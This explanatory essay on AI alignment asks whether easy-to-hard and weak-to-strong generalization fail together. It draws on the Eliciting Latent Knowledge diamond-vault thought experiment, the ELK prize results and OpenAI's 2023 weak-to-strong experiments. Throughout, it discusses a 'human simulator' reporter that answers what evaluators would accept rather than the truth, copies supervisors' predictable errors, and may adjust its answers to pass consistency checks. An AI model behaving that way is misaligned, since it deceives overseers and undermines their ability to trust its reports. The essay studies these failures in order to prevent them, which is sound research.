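# Whether easy-to-hard and weak-to-strong generalization fail independently or together

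## The two problems and three meanings of failing together

People usually teach a large language model a task by giving it examples with the right answers, called labels, and adjusting the model until its answers match. Once a model is more capable than its supervisors, they can label only the easier tasks, and some of their labels are wrong. Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, hope that a capable model can overcome both problems. *Easy-to-hard generalization* means training on easy examples with reliable labels and performing well on hard ones. *Weak-to-strong generalization* means that a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels outperforms that supervisor. Some plans for supervising very capable models need both kinds of generalization to work, so it matters whether they fail separately or together.

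Suppose the owner of a small import firm, who spent two years in evening classes in Spanish, wants a language model to check translations of her suppliers' letters. She trains it by marking sample translations right or wrong. She can mark delivery notes and short emails, but mostly can't mark contracts. Even in the emails she makes mistakes, some random and some systematic. One systematic mistake is that she reads *actualmente* as "actually" when it means "currently", so she marks the correct translation wrong every time. The model's training text contained far more Spanish than she will ever read, so the model could in principle do better than her on both the contracts and *actualmente*.

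### Scoring the two hopes

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, replaced the human supervisor with a small model. They trained the small model on correct labels and took its predictions on fresh examples as weak labels, meaning labels from a supervisor less capable than the student. They then trained a large model on the weak labels and, for comparison, trained the same large model on correct ones. The score of that comparison model is the *strong ceiling*, a stand-in for everything the large model can do at the task. *Performance gap recovered* (PGR) is the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covers:

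PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak supervisor's score) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor's score)

Suppose the owner judges 70% of contract translations correctly, a model trained on her labels judges 80% correctly, and the same model trained on a professional translator's labels judges 90% correctly. All the figures for the owner and her model are invented. Training on the owner's labels gains 10 of the 20 points between 70% and 90%, so the PGR is 50%. A student that only matches the owner has a PGR of zero, and a worse one has a negative PGR.

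It isn't obvious that PGR should ever be positive, since training rewards the student for agreeing with the owner even when she is wrong. Burns and colleagues argue that the supervisor doesn't need to teach the large model new skills, only to draw out what it can already do. But they also point out that a student trained simply to fit the weak labels should, with unlimited data, learn to imitate them perfectly, which gives a PGR of zero. So a good deal depends on the kind of mistake the owner makes. Her slips have no pattern for the student to learn, and they tend to average out over many examples. But her misreading of *actualmente* is a *simulable error*, regular enough for the student to predict and copy.

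For the other hope, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, defined hardness by people's ability to label an item correctly, and estimated it from such things as school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. They compared three versions of one model on hard test questions: trained on easy data, trained on hard data, and merely prompted with the question. Their *supervision gap recovered* (SGR) is

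SGR = (easy − unsupervised) / (hard − unsupervised)

If the owner's model judges 60% of contracts correctly with no training, 84% after training on correctly marked emails and 90% after training on correctly marked contracts, the SGR is 24/30, or 80%.

Comparing the two scores can mislead because they start from different baselines. PGR measures improvement over the supervisor, while SGR measures improvement over the untrained strong model. Hase and colleagues chose the SGR baseline because an untrained strong model can easily beat a trained weak one. Suppose the owner's model had judged 78% of contracts correctly before she marked anything, and her labels brought it to 80%. The PGR would still be 50%, even though her labels added only two points. An SGR of 80% beside a PGR of 50% therefore does not show that hard tasks are the smaller problem, and multiplying the two scores does not predict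 what happens when both problems are present.

Explanations of success and failure on either measure often appeal to *salience*. A salient concept is a feature that the model represents prominently, so that a little training or prompting makes the model base its answers on it. Burns and colleagues suggest testing for salience by freezing the model, fitting a simple linear classifier to its internal activations, and measuring how well the classifier recovers the concept. They list a good definition of salience among the open questions. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses the word comparatively, to discuss data in which some other feature, such as a statement's political leaning or its agreement with what people believe, is more salient to the model than truth. An explanation based on salience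 is circular if the only evidence that a feature was salient is that the model ended up basing its answers on it. Avoiding this requires a separate measure of salience, such as the linear classifier.

### New inputs and changed labels

Here *p*(*x*) is how often each input appears, and *p*(*y*|*x*) describes which label a given input gets. In *covariate shift*, *p*(*x*) changes and *p*(*y*|*x*) does not. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to sort cartoons, where a cat is still labeled a cat. In *concept shift*, the inputs stay the same and *p*(*y*|*x*) changes. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives the extreme case of a yes-or-no task with the two answers swapped, so that the original and swapped tasks give opposite labels to every input.

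If the owner marks emails correctly and then uses the model on contracts, she has a covariate shift, specifically a *difficulty shift*, which means the examples the model is trained on differ in difficulty from those it is used on. Her *actualmente* labels are concept shift, because they define the task slightly differently, as producing "translations the owner would accept". Her slips are noise. Burns and colleagues likewise call training on easy data "a classic covariate shift problem" and say that their main experiments, which use weak labels, are more about concept shift and noise.

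That division becomes unclear when the training and test inputs do not overlap. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows why. The usual measure of concept shift averages, over inputs, the difference between the labelling rule in training and the rule in use. Where the training data has no inputs, the training rule can take any value without contradicting the data, so the average is arbitrary. In the owner's case, if her examples include no contracts, they do not determine her standard for contracts. "Mark correct translations right" and "mark right whatever the owner would accept" may agree on every email and differ on the first contract. A model that learns the second rule is what alignment theorists call a human simulator. The training data alone cannot show whether such a model failed because the inputs were new or because it learned the wrong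 concept.

Chen and Xia address this by pairing test inputs with nearby training inputs and comparing labels within the pairs. They form the pairs using entropic optimal transport, which looks for a way to move one distribution onto the other with little total movement. This gives a definite number, but the number depends on what counts as nearby. For example, a clause in a contract can look a lot like a sentence in an email but be far harder to translate.

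A 2019 bound by Zhao and colleagues, restated by Chen and Xia, does not settle whether the loss from both problems at once is larger or smaller than the sum of the separate losses. For two-way classification, it limits the error on new data to at most the error on the training data, plus a distance between the two sets of inputs, plus a difference between the two labelling rules. Adding these terms can give the impression that the two kinds of damage also add, but the sum is only an upper limit, and the actual losses can lie anywhere beneath it.

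In practice, the two problems usually occur together, because supervisors become less accurate as the material becomes less familiar. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, give the example of a radiologist who misreads scans from an unfamiliar machine. They define PGR using three separate datasets: one for training the supervisor, one that the supervisor labels for the student, and one for testing. Burns and colleagues had assumed that all three come from the same distribution. When Jeon and colleagues drew the labelled data from a different distribution than the supervisor's training data, the student ended up worse than its supervisor with some kinds of corrupted image. *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026) calls the general case *supervision drift*, in which the relation between inputs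 and weak labels itself changes from one setting to another, so that the owner's marks on emails and her marks on contracts are in effect the work of two different supervisors.

### Interaction, correlation and shared cause

"The two hopes fail together" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them often passes for evidence for another.

It can mean *interaction* within one training run. The owner trains a model on labels that are both weak and confined to emails, and the loss differs from the sum of the losses each problem causes alone.

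Failing together can mean *correlation* across tasks or models. In this sense, easy-to-hard and weak-to-strong generalization fail together if, when measured separately on Spanish contracts, Polish invoices, medical questions and so on, they tend to be poor in the same cases. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much correlation can matter. If ten safeguards each fail with probability 0.1, and any one of them would be enough, the probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion if their failures are independent and 0.1 if they are perfectly correlated.

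Failing together can also mean having a *shared cause*, where one mechanism in the model produces both failures. Engineers call it a *common-mode failure* when one cause defeats two safeguards at once. The candidate cause is that the model's most salient idea of a correct answer is "what the supervisor would say". The natural test is to make that concept less salient, which should improve both kinds of generalization if it is the shared cause.

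Two failures can interact without sharing a cause. The owner's model might need contracts in its training data to learn legal vocabulary, and might need correct labels to learn *actualmente*. These mechanisms are separate, but the model will fail on a contract clause that requires both pieces of knowledge if it lacks either one, so the losses do not simply add. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, a guide for medical researchers, warns that an interaction may have no meaningful causal interpretation. An interaction in Spanish also does not show that the two failures rise and fall together across languages.

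Correlation between the two failures also doesn't prove that they share a cause or interact. Legal Spanish may combine a steep jump in difficulty with an unusual number of false friends, so that both kinds of generalization do badly there for unrelated reasons. Weaker models may do badly at everything, which would produce a correlation across models. And the two failures can be closely correlated across a hundred tasks even if their losses add exactly within each task, without interacting.

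A shared cause can leave neither trace. If the mechanism is equally strong in every task, its effect doesn't vary across tasks, so it produces no correlation. Suppose training on emails alone makes the model apply the owner's standard to idioms, and her weak labels make it apply that standard to false friends. One mechanism then causes errors on two separate sets of items, and the losses add. A shared cause can even make the joint loss look small, because once the model answers as the owner would, a further push in the same direction changes little.

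### A two-by-two design

Interaction is the easiest of the three to measure. The design comes from factorial clinical trials, in which doctors give patients treatment A, treatment B, both or neither. Here the treatments are weak labels and easy-only training data, and the outcome is accuracy on hard test items whose true answers the experimenters know. The training sets should be the same size, as they were when Burns and colleagues varied difficulty, because otherwise a loss from having less data would look like a loss from having only easy data.

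With invented numbers for the owner's model, accuracy on contracts might be:

| | Trained on all difficulties | Trained on easy items only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 90% | 84% |
| Weak labels | 80% | ? |

Easy-only training costs 6 points and weak labels cost 10. If the losses add, the missing cell is 90 − 16 = 74%.

Suppose instead that it comes out at 66%. The joint loss is 24 points, 8 more than the sum, so the problems have compounded. This could happen, for example, if varied, difficult texts had kept the model from learning the owner's regular errors. When the model has only emails to learn from, her rule fits the data well and nothing in the data favors a different one.

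Or suppose it comes out at 83%. The joint loss is 7 points, 9 fewer than the sum. We would expect this if most of the owner's mistakes are in the contracts, since leaving out the contracts also leaves out most of the bad labels. She does better to discard her hard examples than to keep them (83% against 80%). This effect would appear in an experiment that let the owner label naturally, but not in one that held the share of wrong labels equal in both columns, so the two experiments measure different things, though both are legitimate.

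Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, write the additive interaction as *p*₁₁ − *p*₁₀ − *p*₀₁ + *p*₀₀, where the subscripts show which treatments were present. Applied to accuracies, the 66% case gives 66 − 84 − 80 + 90 = −8, the same 8 points with the sign reversed because the formula counts successes rather than losses. They add that such trials often have too few participants to detect interactions. The same problem applies here because the estimate includes the noise from all four cells. With a separate set of 500 test items for each cell, its standard error is about 3.4 points, so an interaction of 8 points would probably be detectable, but one of 2 points would not.

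Whether losses "add" also depends on the scale. Subtraction gives an expected accuracy of 74%. Error rates can equally be compared as ratios. Easy-only training multiplies errors by 1.6 (from 10% to 16%) and weak labels double them, so the two together should give 32% errors, or 68% accuracy. On odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, the expected accuracy is 70%. An observed 72% would then count as compounding by subtraction but as the reverse by odds. Walter and Belo note that the absence of an interaction on one scale directly implies an interaction on another, and *Annual Research Review*, an article on developmental disorders, warns that even the direction can flip. That article favors plain differences for public-health decisions and ratios when the theory is that causes act in successive stages. By the same reasoning, an owner who wants to know how many bad contracts will get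 past her should subtract, while a researcher with a theory of the mechanism should use the scale that the theory implies. Results of 66% and 83% fall outside the range from 68% to 74%, so they keep their direction on all three scales.

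## The argument that both failures come from simulating the supervisor

The idea that one cause could produce both failures comes from a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. In the thought experiment, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The system includes a *predictor*, a model that uses camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted footage, and the system looks for actions whose footage they would rate highly.

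Many action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might end with a thief blocking the camera's view with a screen that shows a picture of the diamond. The predicted footage would look fine, but the predictor could hardly have produced it without representing the screen somewhere in its calculations.

To get at that information, Christiano and colleagues add a *reporter*, a second output that shares the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People cannot train the reporter on the complicated cases, because they would often give it wrong answers. The obvious plan relies on easy-to-hard generalization. People let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is clumsy and visible, and train the reporter on their own answers about those cases, hoping that it will also answer honestly about the complicated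 ones.

Training could produce either of two very different reporters. For concreteness, the report supposes that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets, networks of linked variables in which evidence about one changes the probabilities of others. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the human's has a single variable for where the diamond is. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into the human's. It finds the diamond in the thief's bag and answers "no". A *human simulator* takes only the actions and the footage from the predictor, infers what a person would conclude from them, and answers "yes". The two reporters correspond to the two rules that fit the import-firm owner's emails equally well, one based on what is correct and the other on what she would accept.

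### What easy questions leave open

If people answer every easy question correctly, the translator and the simulator give the same answers throughout training. They therefore have the same loss (the error that training reduces), and more data of the same kind cannot distinguish them. Which one training produces depends on the procedure's *inductive bias*, its tendency to find one solution rather than another when both fit the data equally well. In Bayesian terms, this is its prior.

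*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this point. In one example, a model answers questions about the weather. Its developers can check its answers about temperature, rain and wind against measurements, but they have no measurement of sunshine, so the reward cannot depend directly on whether an answer about sunshine is true. The theorem covers training methods that depend only on behavior and have no preference among equally capable models. No such method is certain to produce an honest model, even if all the feedback is correct, because it may produce one that gives the answers its evaluators would mark as true. The theorem does not show that dishonesty is likely, since a network with a strong bias toward translation could still turn out honest nearly every time.

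Correct answers to harder questions would help separate the two reporters. Christiano and colleagues consider having a trusted person operate the vault and try to fool others who watch the footage. The operator knows what really happened, so a reporter that simulates the watchers would be shown to answer incorrectly whenever a trick succeeds. But a better simulator could check the footage for every trick a person might think of. It would fail only on tricks that rely on something no person understands, and the operator cannot deliberately produce examples of those. AI assistants could extend what people understand and so rule out this simulator too, but not one that simulates people with AI assistants.

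Another possibility is to compare the reporter's answers across many cases. Suppose an action leads to tampering 49% of the time and actually protects the diamond 1% of the time, and people don't know the action is linked to tampering. The diamond then looks safe in about half of the cases. A simulator has to explain this using the human's beliefs, which make tampering and successful protection equally likely, so it reports each about 25% of the time. It almost never reports both, because either one is enough to explain the footage. Its reports of the two events are therefore strongly negatively correlated. A translator's reports would not be, because the events are independent in the predictor's model. Christiano and colleagues reply that a bad reporter might learn to adjust its answers to pass such checks, but they say this reply is far from conclusive.

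### Predictable errors as evidence

When people make predictable mistakes in labeling, the simulator copies them and the translator does not, so the simulator has the lower loss. How many mistakes it takes to change which reporter training produces depends on the prior. The following illustration uses invented numbers and treats training as Bayesian updating, which only roughly describes how neural networks learn.

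Suppose the translator starts out 1,000 times as probable as the simulator, and that, with 5% label noise, a right-or-wrong mark agrees with the reporter's answer 95% of the time under either hypothesis. When the owner marks an email correctly, her mark has a probability of 0.95 under both hypotheses, so the odds stay at 1,000 to 1 no matter how many such emails she marks. When she marks a correct translation of *actualmente* as wrong, her mark has a probability of 0.95 under the simulator hypothesis and 0.05 under the translator hypothesis, so the odds move 19-fold toward the simulator.

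| Predictable errors in the training data | Resulting odds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 to 1 for the translator |
| 1 | 53 to 1 for the translator |
| 2 | 2.8 to 1 for the translator |
| 3 | 6.9 to 1 for the simulator |

The supervisor's random slips do not change the odds between the two reporters, because neither can predict them and both assign a slip a probability of 0.05.

The number of predictable errors matters, not their share of the data. If one label in a thousand contains such an error, 3,000 labels contain about three, which is enough to put the simulator ahead. A larger dataset with the same error rate therefore makes things worse. Reducing the random noise doesn't help either. With 1% noise instead of 5%, each predictable error multiplies the odds in favor of the simulator by 99, so two are enough.

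The prior of 1,000 to 1 is arbitrary. In one common formal treatment, each extra bit needed to write down a hypothesis halves its prior probability. A ratio of 1,000 to 1 is then a difference of only about ten bits, which is very small for two procedures inside a large neural network. If the translator were 10,000 bits shorter than the simulator, the owner would have to make about 2,350 predictable errors to cancel its advantage. No number of correctly marked emails would produce a translator if the simulator were shorter by the same amount.

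What the owner gains by leaving out contracts depends on the prior. If the prior favors the translator and most of her predictable errors are in the contracts, leaving them out removes most of the evidence for the simulator, and the translator stays ahead. But if the prior favors the simulator by 10 to 1, the odds stay at 10 to 1 even after she removes every error, because the remaining emails favor neither. To change the odds, she needs correct labels on items she would have mislabeled. One such contract clause, labeled by a professional translator, would bring them to about 2 to 1 against the simulator.

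The calculation also implies that, in the two-by-two design, the joint loss is at most the sum of the separate losses. A perfect simulator of the owner fits her marks on contracts as well as her marks on emails, so her contract marks are never evidence against it. If the prior favors the simulator, either problem alone is enough to produce it, and having both adds nothing. If the prior favors the translator, training on correctly marked emails does no harm, and leaving the contracts out of her weakly labeled data can only reduce the damage from her errors. If experiments found that the two problems compound, that would be evidence against this version of the argument, but not against a version with a cruder simulator that copies only a few of the owner's habits. Her marks on contracts might contradict a rule that fits her marks on emails, and leaving the contracts out would then remove evidence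 against the copying.

Christiano and colleagues leave human errors to an appendix and concentrate on the prior, because a training method with a sufficiently strong bias toward the translator would also tolerate some errors, while perfect labels would do nothing about a bias toward the simulator. They suggest reducing errors by penalizing the reporter only when a person is confident that another answer is clearly better, or by having an AI critic point out how a label might be wrong. They also suggest finding the few labels that most influence the reporter's answers in disputed cases, then checking or discarding them. They report that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about the same problem earlier, put more weight on errors in the data. They think a reporter that needs a billion labels might tolerate an error rate of only about one in a billion.

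### Which reporter is simpler

Some evidence suggests that neural networks favor simple solutions. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which networks learn simple functions earlier in training than complex ones. It suggests that a model with a good prior understanding of a task may correct some of its supervisor's errors, because the intended rule is simpler than the rule plus the errors. But systematic errors can also follow a simple rule, such as "agree with the user", which fits a lot of badly judged feedback.

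Christiano and colleagues accept that the translator is simpler than the simulator when the predictor is small. The translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, whereas the simulator needs the whole human picture of the world and a way to reason with it. But a larger predictor may need a larger translator, while the simulator's size depends only on the human.

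The report illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Suppose the predictor tracks every cell, while people see only the number of live cells in each large block and think in terms of a few kinds of moving object. The translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The simulator needs only the objects' typical behavior, so its length grows more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the simulator could be shorter. The example shows that the simulator can be simpler, not that it usually is. That is enough for the report's purpose, because its method is to reject any training strategy that fails in some conceivable case.

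A penalty on computing time might favor the translator, because the translator can reuse the predictor's work on what happened, while the simulator has to start from the footage and work out what a person would conclude. Christiano and colleagues found this proposal harder to defeat than a penalty on complexity. It fails, though, if the training questions take little reasoning to answer, which is likely for easy questions. Under this penalty, the prior depends on the difficulty of the questions, which the odds calculation leaves out. Hard questions could favor the translator because simulation is slow on them, so excluding them could compound the two problems in another way.

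In a language model, total length may matter less to the comparison. A predictor that has learned a lot about people already contains a model of how they answer questions, and a reporter could reuse it. Christiano and colleagues set this possibility aside because they thought a reporter that simulates people from scratch would be harder to rule out, but reuse seems more realistic for the owner's model. For example, representing the belief among learners of Spanish that *actualmente* means "actually" helps a model predict what they write, and representing the word's real meaning helps it predict what native speakers write. If the model has learned both, neither reporter needs to build much, and the outcome depends on which concept is more salient. Researchers have studied this in deliberately simple cases. One of OpenAI's 2023 experiments put the supervisor's label in the prompt, so that copying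 it took no skill. Another group trained models to answer truthfully for "Alice" and with set errors for "Bob".

### The reply from natural abstractions

A direct translator stays short if the predictor's concepts resemble human ones. The *natural abstractions* hypothesis gives a reason to expect that they will. Some information is useful for predicting many different things, so any good predictor would benefit from summarizing it. A scratch on the diamond in one frame of the footage helps predict how the diamond looks in hundreds of others, which makes it efficient to represent the diamond as one object. If a screen later shows a copy without the scratch, the early frames stop predicting the later ones, so the predictor has to represent the copy as a separate object.

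*Natural Latents* (2025) formalizes this idea by considering two agents who make the same predictions about the same environment, possibly using different hidden variables. It gives conditions under which one agent's hidden variable is guaranteed to be a function of the other's. Roughly, the variable must account for the statistical dependence between separate parts of the data, and each part must be enough to work out the variable's value. If the conditions hold approximately, so does the conclusion. The paper cites people's ability to communicate through language, and similarities between concepts in different AI systems, as evidence that many concepts do converge.

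This weakens the argument that the translator must keep getting more complicated, but it does not show that training will find a translator. A function from the predictor's variables to the human's may exist and still be long. The concept the simulator uses, the watcher's belief about the diamond, may also be natural, since one can infer it from what the watcher says, writes down and does next, much as one can infer the diamond's position from many frames. A predictor could have good summaries of both the diamond and the watcher's belief about it, and then the labels on easy examples would fit either.

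The predictor may also not track facts that do not affect the footage. Once the screen is up, it may not need to work out where the real diamond is, and then there is nothing to translate. The hypothesis is also most plausible for predictors that are not too much more capable than people, because a predictor with enough computing power might do better by tracking molecules than by modeling diamonds and thieves.

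### A reporter that reasons for itself

*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, a forum post, argues that the difficulty described in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) does not come from models wanting to please, although readers can easily take it that way. A reporter trained on questions that people can answer may learn to work out the answers for itself, by reasoning like a person or in some other way, without consulting the predictor's knowledge. It then fails on harder questions, whether it aims at truth or at approval, because its training did not give it the ability to answer them.

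The post argues that a model trained on perfect labels is more likely to learn to find the answer than to predict what people think, because predicting people requires the same reasoning plus the extra step of attributing it to someone. The model becomes more likely to learn to predict people only as human biases become visible in the labels.

A self-reasoning reporter matters for the claim of a shared cause because it is a third candidate in the odds calculation. It fits correctly marked emails as well as the other two do. But unless it happens to share the owner's misreading of *actualmente*, it gives her wrong marks a probability of 0.05, just as the translator does, so her errors are no evidence for it. Training on easy questions alone could produce such a reporter, and it would fail on contracts without any tendency to copy her. Easy-to-hard generalization would then fail for lack of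 ability, and weak-to-strong generalization because of imitation. Making "what the supervisor would say" less salient would help only with the weak-to-strong failure.

The two explanations predict different mistakes. A simulator should miss the same hard questions as the supervisor and give the same wrong answers. A self-reasoner should often miss different ones, although some overlap is likely if it reasons in a similar way to the supervisor. An experimenter therefore can't identify a simulator from a low score on hard questions alone, without comparing the student's errors with the supervisor's. The self-reasoning account seems most natural for a reporter that starts out knowing little. A pretrained language model may already have the ability a hard question requires, in which case its failure needs another explanation.

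### The ELK prizes

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited outsiders to find a training method that would reliably produce the translator. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* described the worry that a search for any mapping between the two Bayes nets would end up with the simulator. According to its *ELK prize results*, the center received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions, for a total of $274,000. A proposal won a prize if it defeated every counterexample the center had already listed. The center then described further cases in which the main families of proposals would fail.

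Many of those cases assume that simulation is much simpler and faster than translation. One family of proposals would reward reporters whose answers vary with what is really happening, even when the footage looks the same. The center replied that a simulator could produce this variation by treating the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers and using them to pick among the stories a person would find plausible. This is easier than translating only if simulation was already easier. The contest therefore showed how hard it is to find a training method that works even when the simulator is simpler, but it gave little evidence about how often the simulator is simpler.

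One of the prize-winning ideas was to train a series of reporters for gradually more capable predictors. Translation may be the easiest solution for the simplest predictor, and each later reporter would need only a small change from the one before. Machine-learning researchers often have a similar hope, that a model that is honest early in training will stay honest. The center's counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second, quite different way of making predictions. Extending the translator to cover the new part might require a larger change than adding a simulator for that part alone. The reporter would then translate some of the predictor's knowledge and simulate people for the rest. It could still score well above its supervisor on hard questions, so a positive score for performance gap recovered does not rule out simulation.

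Other entrants proposed to train on a series of increasingly careful evaluators and extrapolate to a perfect one. The center objected that the model might learn to simulate an evaluator somewhat better than any in the series. Tagging each label with the quality of its evaluator would prevent that, but the model might then learn the process that produced the labels for each tag, and behave badly when given a tag that could never have occurred in training.

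Harris and colleagues have since tried something close to this on a small scale. In one experiment they trained a model on politically slanted articles, each tagged with its slant, and then asked for unbiased ones. An automated judge rated 64.8% of the responses even-handed, against 49.8% when the training data had no tags. The original model scored 82.0% before the slanted training, so the tags prevented a little under half of the drop.

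In their second experiment, a model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. The reward for wrongly agreeing varied with a tag for how suggestible the evaluator was. When the test-time tag indicated an evaluator who was not suggestible at all, the model approved 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without tags, though three of the nine training runs did not improve. This is a mild test of extrapolation because training already rewarded the truthful answer more than wrongly agreeing in the lower half of the suggestibility range. In the diamond case, by contrast, no evaluator in the series can see the theft.

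The Alignment Research Center itself moved away from judging reporters by their answers. Its *Finding gliders in the game of life* describes an attempt to locate a hidden object inside a model by looking for the reason parts of the model's output are correlated. A diamond and a picture of a diamond can produce the same footage for different reasons.

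## OpenAI's 2023 experiments on weak labels and easy data

Two years after *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Burns and colleagues measured the effects of weak labels and of easy-only training on the same family of language models. They studied the two problems mostly in separate experiments, so their results cover three cells of the two-by-two design and include almost nothing for the fourth. The models were pretrained versions of GPT-4 in many sizes, trained to predict text but not further trained as chatbots. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest.

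### Weak labels on three kinds of task

The first kind of task used 22 public language datasets, covering topics such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text. Burns and colleagues turned each dataset into yes-or-no questions, about half of which had the answer yes. The supervisor labeled each question for the student with an estimated probability that the answer was yes. The second task used chess puzzles from the website Lichess, in which the model had to name the best next move given the game's moves so far. The third was *reward modeling*, predicting which of two chatbot responses a person preferred. OpenAI used such predictions to train ChatGPT, so this task is the closest of the three to how people supervise models.

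Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, but by very different amounts:

| Task | PGR from training on weak labels | With a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Over 20% even across the widest gaps, often over 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% across some small gaps | PGR falls |
| Reward modeling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Little change |

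A positive PGR does not show that the weak labels helped. In chess, some students trained by very weak supervisors did worse than the same model did *zero-shot*, with no training on puzzles. The model could already play fairly well because its pretraining data included games between players rated 1800 or higher, a strong club standard.

In *bootstrapping*, the smallest model labels data for a slightly larger one, which then labels data for the next, and so on. Taking three small steps instead of one large one also raised PGR on chess, especially for the largest students. It helped only a little on the language datasets and not at all on reward modeling.

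The language results may be too favorable, because the pretraining text probably contained many similar questions with people's answers. Burns and colleagues therefore also tested students pretrained on unlabeled images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which got 56.6% of the test images right. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 58%. A stronger student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of 42%. The stronger student improved more on AlexNet, but its PGR was lower because its ceiling was much higher. Both students outperformed their supervisor, so weak-to-strong generalization does not depend on the model having seen people do the task.

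### The confidence loss

The largest improvement on the language datasets came from changing what the student trains on. Burns and colleagues added a term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even where they contradict the weak labels:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂(x))

CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the student's probability moves away from a target. f(x) is the student's probability that the answer is yes, f_w(x) is the weak label, and f̂(x) is the student's prediction rounded to 0 or 1. The rounding cutoff varies by batch so that half the examples in each batch round up, which builds in the assumption that half the answers are yes. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

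Because cross-entropy is linear in the target, this is the same as training the student on a weighted average of the weak label and its own rounded guess. Suppose the import-firm owner is 80% sure that a correct translation of *actualmente* is wrong. The weak label for "right" is then 0.2, and ordinary training pulls the student toward 0.2. If the student leans toward "right" and α is 0.75, the new target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8, so it trains toward its own guess. But if it leans toward "wrong", perhaps because it has already picked up her misreading, the target is 0.05, and training reinforces the error more than her label alone would.

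The confidence loss therefore depends on the student's predictions leaning toward the truth early in training, as those of the largest students apparently did on the language datasets. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. In a summary for general readers, Burns and colleagues wrote that GPT-4 trained with a GPT-2-level supervisor performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The confidence loss was slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students, and it did not work on the ChatGPT preference data.

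For reward modeling, Burns and colleagues also tried first training the student to predict the text of the conversations, ignoring which response people had preferred. They hoped this would make the quality of a response more salient to the student. It raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points, even when measured against a ceiling model that had the same extra training. This is some evidence that low salience was part of the problem, but some of the responses came from people or stronger models, so training on them may also have taught the student something about good answers.

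### Easy data with correct labels

A weak supervisor usually does well on easy examples and badly on hard ones, and a student might learn that pattern along with the task. To study the shift from easy to hard examples by itself, Burns and colleagues trained only on easy examples with correct labels.

The chess experiments measured a puzzle's difficulty by its Lichess rating. Lichess treats each attempt at a puzzle as a game between the puzzle and a person, and gives both an Elo rating, the usual score for chess players. The researchers trained models on puzzles rated below a cap, which they set at six levels from 800 to 1300. They used 50,000 puzzles for each cap except the lowest, where only about 25,000 were available. The trained models beat the zero-shot model on the test puzzles as a whole, but did about the same or slightly worse on puzzles rated 2000 or more.

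The improvement extended beyond the training range, often to puzzles rated 1500 or higher, but not to the hardest ones. On the hard puzzles, the gain from easy training was zero or slightly negative, so the supervision gap recovered (SGR) would also be about zero, provided training on hard puzzles helps at all. Someone who looked only at the average over all puzzles would have concluded that easy training worked.

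These labels contain no supervisor errors, so the failure on hard puzzles cannot come from copying errors. The model could still have learned the wrong concept, such as the move an ordinary player would find instead of the best move. These are usually the same move on a puzzle rated 900, so training on easy puzzles alone does little to separate the two concepts, and a model that has read many human games may well represent both. Another possible explanation is that easy puzzles give no practice in the long calculations that hard ones need. As with the simulator and the self-reasoner, only the model's choice of wrong moves could distinguish these explanations, but the chess experiment reports only accuracy.

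Language questions don't come with difficulty ratings, so Burns and colleagues made two measures of their own. For the first, they trained models of several sizes on correct labels and recorded which ones answered each question correctly when it was not in their training data. A question's difficulty was the size of the smallest model that got it right, provided that all larger models did too. For example, if only the second smallest of four models got a question wrong, the question's difficulty was the size of the third smallest.

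They then varied the maximum difficulty of the training examples, kept the number of examples the same, and tested every model on the same ordinary test set. Accuracy generally rose as they allowed harder examples, so training only on easy data lowered accuracy even with perfect labels. For small students, accuracy rose and then fell, usually once the training examples were too hard for the student to fit. Large students often did well with only easy examples. That is encouraging for supervising capable models, but the test set mixed easy and hard questions, so the average may hide a failure on the hardest ones, as in chess.

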